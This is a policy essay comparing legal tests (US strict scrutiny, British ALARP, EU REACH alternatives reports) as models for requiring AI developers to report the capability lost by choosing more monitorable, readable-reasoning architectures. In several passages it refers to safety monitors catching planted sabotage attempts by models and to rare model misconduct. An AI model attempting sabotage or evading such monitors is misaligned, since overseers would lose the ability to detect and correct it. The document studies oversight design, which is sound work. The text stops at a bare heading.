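Under the First Amendment, courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the law fails if a less restrictive measure would work as well. Congress wrote a similar test into two statutes on religious exercise. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 covers the federal government, and a statute passed in 2000 covers prisons and land use. A person suing under either must first show that a rule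 substantially burdens a sincere religious practice. The government must then prove that it has a compelling interest and that its rule is the least restrictive way to serve it.

### A half-inch beard

Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, believed that his faith required a beard and offered to keep it to half an inch. The prison allowed only quarter-inch beards, and only for prisoners with skin conditions. It argued that prisoners could hide contraband in a beard, or change their appearance by shaving it off. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Holt.

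The Court agreed that prisons need to control contraband and identify prisoners, but it considered only how much applying the ban to Holt furthered those aims. Becket, a law firm that helped represent Holt, points out that Arkansas did not show why guards who already searched hair, clothes and quarter-inch medical beards could not search a half-inch religious one. The prison could identify prisoners by photographing them with and without beards.

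More than 40 other state and federal prison systems allowed similar beards. Howe (2015), in *A unanimous Supreme Court endorses religious liberties in prison*, calls this perhaps even more significant, because it suggested Arkansas's concerns were overblown. Arkansas could still have won by giving persuasive reasons why its prisons were different, but it had none.

A regulator could make an AI developer answer in the same way. If the developer defended a less readable model by pointing to the scientists who use it, the regulator could reply that a readable one would serve most of them just as well. The relevant measure is how much of the benefit would be lost under the alternative design. If several rivals sold equally capable models with readable reasoning, the developer would have to explain why it could not do the same.

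Other developers' practice is weaker evidence about AI models than other prisons' practice is about beards. A rival's model also differs in its data, computing and training, so equal scores do not show that the readable architecture sacrificed no capability. The evidence could also disappear when developers most needed a restraint. If every leading company adopted latent reasoning, each could cite the others as proof that nobody can compete without it.

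### Filters and age checks

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), civil liberties groups challenged the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which made it a crime to post material harmful to minors on the web for commercial purposes unless the site checked its visitors' ages. The groups argued that parents could install filtering software instead, a less restrictive alternative that would leave adults free to read what they liked.

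The U.S. Supreme Court (2004) voted five to four to keep the law on hold until a trial. It accepted that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. But filters could also cover email, and the government had produced no specific evidence that they worked less well than the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), the majority concluded that filters might well be as effective as the law, as well as less restrictive.

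Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that, because parents could already buy filters, the Court should have compared filters alone with filters plus the law, rather than with the law alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that filters keep 70% of the material from children, the law alone keeps out 50%, and the two together keep out 80%. Filters are more effective than the law, but adding the law still keeps out more material. The majority answered that the government could encourage more parents to use filters. If that raised the 70% to 85%, filters alone would keep out more than the law combined with current filter use.

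A developer comparing two AI designs faces the same problem. It might find little difference in safety between a readable model and an opaque one with extra monitoring, but the readable model could be safer if it had the same monitoring. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify which safeguards each design receives.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) limits the reach of *Ashcroft*. Texas required certain commercial websites with sexually explicit content to verify that visitors were 18 or older. SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* records a 6–3 ruling that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally and survived intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny. Texas therefore did not have to prove that filters would fail. Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* that Justice Elena Kagan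 would have applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted adults' access to protected speech on the basis of its content.

The majority treated *Ashcroft* as a case about a law that banned speech for adults as well as children. It kept the least-restrictive-means test but reduced the number of cases in which a government must satisfy it. The comparison in *Ashcroft* was also out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that the 2004 finding compared filters with the age-verification technology of the time. AI architectures change faster than age checks, so an estimate of the capability lost to a more overseeable design could go out of date in months.

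### Proof that the government tried

A government can also lose because it never seriously tried a less restrictive alternative. Massachusetts made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic, with some exceptions. The state wanted to stop people from blocking entrances and harassing patients, but the law also kept away Eleanor McCullen, who wanted to talk quietly to women on their way in.

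All nine justices found the Massachusetts law unconstitutional in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). The majority did not apply strict scrutiny, so the state did not have to choose the least restrictive measure, but it could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It had less restrictive options, such as enforcing traffic rules against people who blocked driveways or letting police order a crowd to disperse. Crowding was apparently a problem only at the Boston clinic on Saturday mornings.

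Massachusetts said it had already tried other laws. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the state could not identify a single prosecution under them in at least 17 years, and that the last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. The state also had not shown that it had considered methods used in other places.

A developer could make a similarly weakly supported claim about a readable architecture, perhaps based on one small experiment with an old model. To tell whether the developer had made a serious attempt, a regulator would need the dates of the trials, the sizes of the models and the effort spent on tuning each design. This information would help address the half-hearted searches that worried Rudin, and the developer should already have most of it.

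### How far the analogy goes

The doctrine restrains governments because they have coercive power and because the Constitution gives speech and religion special protection. A developer that adopts recurrent depth is a private party choosing how to build its product, and nobody has a constitutional right to a model with readable reasoning. Lawmakers who want developers to justify the choice therefore have to create that duty. The better argument for placing the burden on developers is that they run the trials and hold the results.

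The cases also contain very few measurements. Nobody in *Holt* estimated how much more contraband would enter a prison that allowed half-inch beards. The court did not need an estimate, because the side with the burden of proof would lose if it lacked evidence. In a report, by contrast, a developer without evidence could leave a blank. A regulator that approves models could borrow the constitutional approach by presuming that the overseeable design loses no capability until the developer proves otherwise, which would give the developer a strong reason to measure the loss. The presumption would have no effect under a law that only requires disclosure, because the regulator would have no approval decision to make.

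A court also has to either uphold a law or strike it down, which is awkward when the alternative is almost as good. If filters protected 95% as many children as a criminal law while leaving adults' speech alone, many people would choose the filters, but a judge who insisted on equal effectiveness would have to uphold the law. Readers of a capability-cost report could weigh a 5% loss in capability against the gain in monitorability. They would also have to agree on the aim. If a developer defined its aim as the highest possible score on a test, no weaker model could serve it, but a model that scored two points lower might serve perfectly well if the aim were to help programmers fix bugs.

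### When the state compels the report

A developer could challenge the reporting rule itself under the First Amendment, because a law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a court might apply.

| Standard | Where courts apply it | What the government must show |
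|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, to laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to compelling interests |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

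The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule about lawyers' advertisements. Lawyers who offered to work for a share of the winnings had to mention that clients might owe court costs if they lost. For years, courts usually applied this standard to rules requiring businesses to disclose facts.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that less certain. California required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to make disclosures about their services. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes, striking down warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate cause cancer because researchers disagreed about the risk. However, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western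 states, upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that California could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but this law made them address politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen. The court also blocked a law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it would have made businesses give opinions about harmful content.

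These rulings make the wording of a capability-cost duty important. Researchers disagree about whether recurrent depth made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, so a compulsory statement that a model's architecture "reduces human oversight" would look much like the cancer warnings. Both sides could accept a statement that a named monitor caught 55% of planted sabotage attempts, because that is a test result.

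### xAI's challenge to California

The main test of an AI transparency law so far is xAI's suit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is synthetic. xAI, which makes the Grok models, argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets of little use to consumers.

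In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Although he was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for example by proving that the summaries were of limited use to consumers.

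xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had published no ruling by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

A capability-cost duty has a weakness that AB 2013 lacks, because Bernal relied on people's choice between models they can buy, and the alternative design is usually not for sale. A state could answer that the figure describes the product on the market, since buyers can learn from it how much performance the company gained by making the model harder to monitor. This argument is reasonable, but it requires one more step than an argument about the product's own ingredients.

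xAI has also described the general principle it wants. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a drug-pricing case, the company lists things that consumers may want to know but that a business may keep to itself. They include the way the business reached a design decision and its own findings about a product's flaws. If the Supreme Court accepted so broad a right to silence, it would protect almost everything that a capability-cost report is meant to contain.

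An Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases, and the state asks for a narrative account of all the major factors behind each increase, financial or otherwise. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), ruling that the reports are commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on the market. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to take the case. Morgan (2026), who opposes the law, puts the usual chance of review after such a request at roughly 70–75% in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*.

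### Measured facts and opinions about risk

The clearest guidance on wording comes from a Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court treated them differently.

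The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these disclosures as commercial speech and found that requiring them directly served substantial interests, including giving investors accurate information.

The court applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain. Companies would have to collect the data from others or rely on estimates such as industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty when California could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The climate-risk reporting requirement also failed because it made companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their business.

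The ruling is preliminary. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the lower court still has to give its final judgment on the two laws, and both sides can request a rehearing by the full Ninth Circuit. Still, the ruling and the Oregon case give a fair idea of how four versions of a capability-cost duty might fare.

| What the developer must publish | Closest precedent | Legal risk |
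|---|---|---|
| Measured scores for both designs, with the tests, dates and computing used | A company's own emissions | Lowest |
| The reasons it rejected the alternative | Oregon's drug-price narratives | Moderate, and higher if the Supreme Court takes the case |
| An estimate for a full-size alternative it never built | Supply-chain emissions and climate forecasts | High |
| An opinion on whether the extra capability justifies the risk | Climate-risk reports and reports on risks to children | Highest |

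Measured scores are the safest choice. This fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that lawmakers ask for facts instead of judgments, connect those facts to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. An estimate about a developer's own designs is probably somewhat safer than one about suppliers' emissions, because the developer holds the underlying data, but it would still be a prediction about a model that does not exist.

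A duty to publish only existing measurements would give developers a reason not to measure, so lawmakers could separate measuring from publishing. One provision would require the developer to train and test a matched pair of small models, and another would require it to publish the scores. A court would probably review the testing provision more leniently because it regulates conduct more than speech, although a developer might argue that building a model is itself a form of expression. The regulator could then estimate the capability loss for a full-size model and publish the estimate as its own. The Ninth Circuit named state estimates as a less restrictive alternative in the climate case.

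Lawmakers would also have to decide who sees the scores. Oregon posts drug makers' reports online unless an official finds that doing so is against the public interest, and the companies argue that the state is taking their trade secrets without compensation. A precise figure for how much capability an architecture adds could be just as valuable to an AI developer's rivals. Filing the scores confidentially with a regulator would weaken that objection and probably reduce the First Amendment risk. But a developer could cite confidential filing as a less restrictive alternative to any law that required publication, and the state would have to show why the public also needed the figures.

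## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable in British safety law

Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. British safety law has a general rule for similar trade-offs. A business must reduce risks to people as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and it may refuse a further precaution only if the cost would be grossly more than the precaution is worth.

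### The mine owner's scales

The standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The board argued that shoring up all its roads would be too expensive, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it.

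Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The duty ends only where the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner has to make this calculation before the accident, so a company that first compares its options when preparing for trial has done so too late.

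The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same idea to almost every workplace. Employers must protect their workers, and anyone else their business might endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer on trial must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Criminal law seldom puts the burden of proof on the accused, but the Court of Appeal upheld this rule in 2002, partly because the employer knows what precautions it could have taken. The same reasoning would support placing the burden of proof on AI developers.

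### Good practice first, arithmetic last

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of this law, tells its inspectors to begin with good practice, and most cases are resolved at that step. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defines good practice as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, after discussion with employers, unions and specialists. A company that wants to use a different method must show that it works at least as well.

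If the technology is new or the situation is complex, the company follows whatever good practice exists and then considers what else it could do. It can often use common sense to decide whether a further measure is worth the money. For example, £1 million is plainly too much to spend on saving five workers from bruised knees, but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Formal cost-benefit analysis comes last, for cases that remain unclear. Unlike in an ordinary business calculation, the company must adopt the measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. HSE also warns that a company cannot rely on the analysis alone or use it to undermine established good practice.

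A few unusually careful companies do not create a new legal standard by themselves. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells inspectors not to enforce a stricter practice until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. If one AI company kept its models' reasoning readable, its rivals would therefore not have to do the same, at least until a regulator endorsed the practice.

Some risks are too high for any such calculation to justify. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. According to UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, the upper limit of tolerable risk is an annual chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below an annual chance of 1 in a million, companies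 usually have to do little beyond following good practice. Most of the detailed argument is about risks between these limits.

The limits on individual risk would be a poor guide to AI. If a widely used system imposed a seemingly negligible annual risk of death of 1 in a million on 60 million people, 60 of them would be expected to die each year. Pipeline operators have a milder version of this problem, so they also plot how often an accident might cause a given number of casualties.

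### The chemical plant

HSE's worked example appears in a 2004 draft of its guidance, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). A chemical plant will run for 25 years, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. To find what it would be worth to eliminate the risk, the company calculates for each kind of harm

number of people × value of preventing one case × 1/100,000 × 25 years.

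| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

HSE then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which sets how far costs may exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross. The example uses a factor of 10 because the explosion would be serious, giving a spending limit of about £82,000. A £50,000 blast wall that removed the risk would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since it costs six times what it saves, but under ALARP the company would probably have to build it.

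HSE has no formula for the factor. It told the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that the factor could be up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Some of its inspectors still start from those figures. UKOPA recommends 10 to pipeline operators that have not set their own factor, and puts the current value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million, so the £82,000 limit would be considerably higher today.

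The company may count as costs what it spends on installation, training and maintenance, and any continuing loss of output because the measure slows the plant. It must subtract any savings and leave out unnecessarily expensive versions of the measure. If the work only postpones production, the company can count little more than the interest on the delayed income. These rules would stop an AI developer treating a three-month delay as three months of lost revenue, though it could argue that it would permanently lose some customers to rivals.

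HSE also wants companies to test their assumptions, because estimates of rare accidents can easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. A £150,000 measure would cost only about 1.8 times the plant's £82,000 limit. The true risk could be three times the estimate, which would raise the limit to £246,000, so the calculation would be weak grounds for rejecting the measure.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

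In industries where one accident can kill many people, companies have to make their argument to a regulator in advance. The offshore duty followed the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies the major hazards and shows that it has controlled them. The inquiry also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to HSE from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Regulations requiring safety cases followed in 1992.

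HSE now reviews offshore safety cases jointly with OPRED, the government's offshore environmental regulator. A company may not operate an installation until the two regulators have accepted its safety case. The company must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and independent specialists must verify the equipment on which safety depends.

Pipeline operators must prepare a similar document before they finish the design, while a safer alternative is still cheap to adopt. A rule for AI could likewise require developers to make the comparison before their largest training run.

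A safety case can also become a paper exercise. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the plane. Those responsible had assumed the plane was safe because it had been in service for decades, and had treated the document as a formality. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) complains that safety cases for nuclear power have become "excessively detailed" documents written to satisfy regulators, and calls for short statements that the operators themselves understand.

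### Objections to the standard

No court has given authoritative guidance on when a disproportion is gross, and some lawyers doubt that employers should have to show gross disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a remark from a 2011 Supreme Court case that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that mentions only what is reasonably practicable. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate.

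The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) had already reported that disputes over "reasonably practicable" encouraged excessive caution, and it adopted Burges Salmon's proposal almost unchanged. If "proportionate" meant that costs could not exceed benefits, the most the chemical plant would have to spend would fall from £82,000 to £8,200.

In March 2026 the government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. It argued that nuclear regulators had become too cautious, citing a target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for the public near nuclear sites, compared with the 2.6 that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly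 by late September, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late.

The US nuclear regulator has proposed going further by dropping a similar rule, that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thought the idea behind the rule was fair but said the rule had pushed companies towards ever stricter protection because people disagree about what is reasonable.

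HSE replies that a flexible standard lets companies choose the method that suits them and allows for new technology, while good practice settles most disputes. HSE also denies that ALARP means raising standards continually. A company may keep an old plant if upgrading it would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This defence is persuasive for scaffolding, where inspectors have decades of experience, but less so for a technology so new that nobody has settled what good practice is.

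Companies can also misuse the calculation to justify removing a safeguard, which safety specialists call "reverse ALARP". Suppose the chemical plant already has its blast wall, and keeping it for the next 25 years would cost £50,000. The company might argue that demolishing the wall would save that money and add only £8,200 of expected harm. But a plant without a wall would have to build one at that price, so accepting the argument would let companies avoid the disproportion factor by asking whether to remove a safeguard instead of whether to add one. HSE has told its inspectors to allow companies to relax existing controls only in exceptional cases.

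Replacing a readable architecture with a less readable one raises the same problem. A developer might say that the new architecture saves $50 million a year and adds $16 million of expected harm. If the saving had to exceed 10 times the added harm, the developer could switch only by saving more than $160 million a year. The developer could object, though, because HSE lets companies drop standards they set for themselves above what the law requires, and no law has required readable reasoning.

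The European Commission, by contrast, objected that ALARP was too lenient. In Case C-127/05, it argued that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" broke a 1989 directive requiring employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. It read the directive as making employers responsible for any harm to workers unless the cause was exceptional or beyond the employer's control. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. Britain therefore kept its standard, though the court did not rule that ALARP was the best way to protect workers.

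### Proposals to use ALARP for AI

Engineers already face a version of the problem that a capability-cost report would address. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models, such as neural networks, which are harder to understand than established engineering methods. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs. The measure also includes the benefits of using a model, so engineers can compare a complex model with a simpler one numerically. They might find, for example, that a neural network predicts corrosion in a pipe better than the standard formula but makes rare mistakes that nobody can anticipate.

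Frontier developers mostly make safety decisions differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Many also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. The paper warns that a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in danger. If each model were 10% riskier than its predecessor and developers always compared the two, the risk would double in about seven generations, even though each increase would look small.

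Unlike a capability threshold, the ALARP test would require the developer to consider what else it could have done. A model could stay below every threshold and still fail the test if a more overseeable version would have been much safer for a small sacrifice.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, suggests that ALARP could help with the problem of extreme harms. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. Under ALARP, a company could still deploy the system if reducing the risk further would require a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. But no finite sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a regulator that took the infinity literally would have to forbid the system. To apply ALARP, someone still has to put a finite value on the harm and estimate its probability.

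### One side of the scales

A capability-cost figure can be used as the sacrifice that the legal test weighs against the risk. It does this most directly when it states how many times more computing the alternative design needs to match the reference design's score. If the alternative can never match that score, the company would have to estimate the sales it would lose.

Under HSE's checklist, a company can count only the costs it bears. If approvals made customers wait three times as long, the developer could count only the business it lost as a result. It could not count the medical discoveries that a weaker model might fail to make. This could understate what society gives up. The government makes a similar complaint about nuclear regulation, and plans to let the nuclear regulator consider climate, economic growth and national security. AI developers would probably ask for the same treatment.

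Much less is known about the risk side of the comparison. In an invented example, a developer spends $500 million a year on running a model, and a readable version of equal capability would need 10% more computing, a sacrifice of $50 million a year. The developer expects the readable version to prevent four serious break-ins every five years, each of which would do $20 million of damage, so the benefit is $16 million a year. The readable version might also reduce the chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion.

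| Assumed reduction in the yearly chance of disaster | Total benefit a year | Sacrifice ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | 3.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $21 million | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $66 million | 0.8 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could refuse the readable version under the first assumption but not under the second. Under the third, it should adopt the readable version even by an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The sacrifice is the same in every row, and nobody has the evidence to choose between the assumptions. Chemical engineers can study records of leaking valves and failed alarms, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

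Monitorability tests fill only part of this gap. Even if a monitor catches 80% of planted sabotage attempts instead of 50%, a regulator still needs to know how often the model would attempt sabotage in ordinary use, how much damage an attempt would do, and whether the developer would respond to an alarm in time. Behavioural tests can help with the first question, but they may miss rare misconduct.

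HSE's rule is that a lack of certainty is no reason to avoid taking precautions. This would prevent a developer from refusing a cheap safeguard on the ground that its benefit was unproven. It is little help when the safeguard is expensive, because the regulator still has to decide how much expense an unproven benefit can justify.

A regulator could avoid much of the work of weighing reduced risk against lost capability by recognising good practice. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum's preference for architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. Once a regulator had endorsed it, a developer that wanted to depart from it would have to show that its other safeguards, such as reading the model's internal activity, worked at least as well. Showing that readable reasoning greatly reduced capability would not be enough. The loss of capability would matter most when the regulator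 was deciding whether the practice was reasonable enough to endorse.

The 1974 Act would cover only some of the harms involved, because it protects people's health and safety. It would usually not cover a break-in that exposed a company's data, so lawmakers who wanted to apply ALARP to AI would have to write a new duty.

### "As far as technically feasible"

Article 9 of the EU AI Act uses different wording. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. Any remaining risk must also be one they judge acceptable.

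Read literally, Article 9 does not take into account the sacrifice needed to reduce a risk. A more readable recruitment system that needed three times as much computing would still be technically feasible, so the provider would have to build it if it was safer. Asquith drew this distinction in *Edwards*, where he treated what is reasonably practicable as narrower than what is physically possible.

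Other parts of Article 9 soften this. It covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an appropriate balance in carrying out the measures. A provider could use those words to argue that no reasonable company would triple its computing bill for a tiny reduction in risk. Courts have not yet decided how much weight to give this argument. If they accept it, they will need evidence of the sacrifice, which a figure for the lost capability would provide. Otherwise, the figure would help only to show whether the safer system could still do its job.

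Article 9 also applies to systems for particular high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. General-purpose models have separate duties and their own code of practice, so Article 9 would not govern whether OpenAI could give such a model recurrent depth.

### Reasonable alternative designs

In the United States, a court can compare two designs after a product has injured someone. Under an influential 1998 restatement of product-liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts weigh the safety gained against the effects on price and performance, so sacrifice matters as it does under ALARP, but the test lacks ALARP's bias towards safety. The injured person usually has to prove that the alternative existed. In California, however, once the injured person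 has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Plaintiffs can have an expert testify that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product, without having to build it. For a frontier model, the expert could only guess without the developer's figures, which a report on the capability lost would supply. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the Character.AI chatbot to go forward.

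The plaintiff also has to show that the alternative design would probably have prevented or reduced the injury. Suppose a monitor catches 50 of every 100 sabotage attempts by the reference design and would catch 80 with the alternative, including the same 50. With the alternative, it would have caught 30 of the 50 attempts it missed, so there is a 60% chance that it would have caught the attempt that did the damage. That would satisfy a court that requires causation to be more likely than not. If the monitor would have caught only 52 with the alternative, the chance falls to 4%, and the plaintiff would lose even if the alternative sacrificed no capability.

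A developer might instead argue in its defence that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law whose abstract LawAI has published, rejects this defence. It argues that opacity results from developers' choices, often to favour accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, and is not inherent in advanced AI. Where those choices make unexpected harm more likely, it says courts should relax the foreseeability requirement in the injured person's favour.

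The argument is stronger for some kinds of opacity than for others. No developer can yet build a frontier model whose weights people can read, and OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to greater intelligence. But developers choose whether to add recurrent depth or use training that shortens a model's reasoning. A developer that had compared versions with and without these features could hardly claim that it had no choice, and a court could see from its figures what it had gained by choosing the less readable version.

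## Alternatives reports under EU chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, adopted in 2006, already requires something close to the report proposed for AI developers. A company that wants to keep using certain hazardous substances must submit an analysis of alternatives, which covers the risks of possible substitutes and whether they are technically and economically feasible. The company bears the burden of proof, as an employer does under ALARP.

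### From application to approval

The duty applies to "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or harm reproduction, once the European Commission has placed them on an authorisation list. Each listed substance has a sunset date, after which companies generally need permission to sell or use it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company applies at least 18 months before the sunset date. If it meets this deadline, it can go on using the substance until the Commission decides.
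2. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) holds a public consultation, in which competitors, customers, governments and campaigners can offer evidence about substitutes.
3. Two expert committees give opinions, one on the risks and the other on the economic case and the alternatives.
4. The Commission drafts a decision, which a committee of member states must approve.
5. If the Commission grants permission, it sets a review period. A company that wants to continue after that must file a new report.

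Some applicants can get approval by showing that they adequately control the risk. For a substance with no known safe level of exposure, the applicant must instead show that the benefits of using it outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists.

The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) defines a suitable alternative as one that is safer and that companies in the EU can buy and use. A process that works only in a laboratory doesn't count. An alternative that other companies use may still be impractical for the applicant. In that case, if the benefits of using the original substance outweigh the risks, the applicant can get permission to keep using it by filing a substitution plan, a commitment to switch on a stated timetable. An AI developer's equivalent would be a promise to return to readable reasoning by a certain date.

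| What the evidence shows | Result |
|---|---|
| No suitable alternative in the EU | Permission, with no substitution plan |
| A suitable alternative in the EU, but not feasible for the applicant or its customers | Permission if the applicant files a substitution plan |
| A suitable alternative that the applicant could use | Refusal |
| More than negligible doubt about whether an alternative exists | Refusal |

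The last row comes from a dispute over two paint pigments.

### The lead chromate pigments

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments that can cause cancer and harm reproduction. Their sunset date was 21 May 2015. In November 2013 DCC Maastricht, representing the manufacturer Dominion Colour Corporation, applied to keep selling both for six uses in paints, plastics and road markings. The application's examples included warning signs, cranes, steel bridges and boot covers for cars.

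In the public consultation, one participant submitted evidence suggesting that, under certain conditions, alternatives were available in the EU for every use in the application. Two member states and Norway later said that nobody in their territory used the pigments for yellow road markings, and one of those member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. According to EEB's *Court of Justice*, a campaign group's account of the case, such paints had disappeared from Sweden about 30 years before.

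The economic committee nevertheless agreed with the company that no suitable alternative existed. It recommended a review period of twelve years for four of the uses and seven for the other two, partly because it considered the risks very low and partly because the pigment industry takes a long time to develop new products.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016 granting an authorisation* (2016) approved all six uses but cut the review periods to seven and four years, citing "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives". It also required the company's customers to explain by the following June why they needed the pigments. The Commission therefore gave permission before receiving much of the justification. Twenty-three member states voted in favour and three against, with two abstentions.

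### Who bears the doubt

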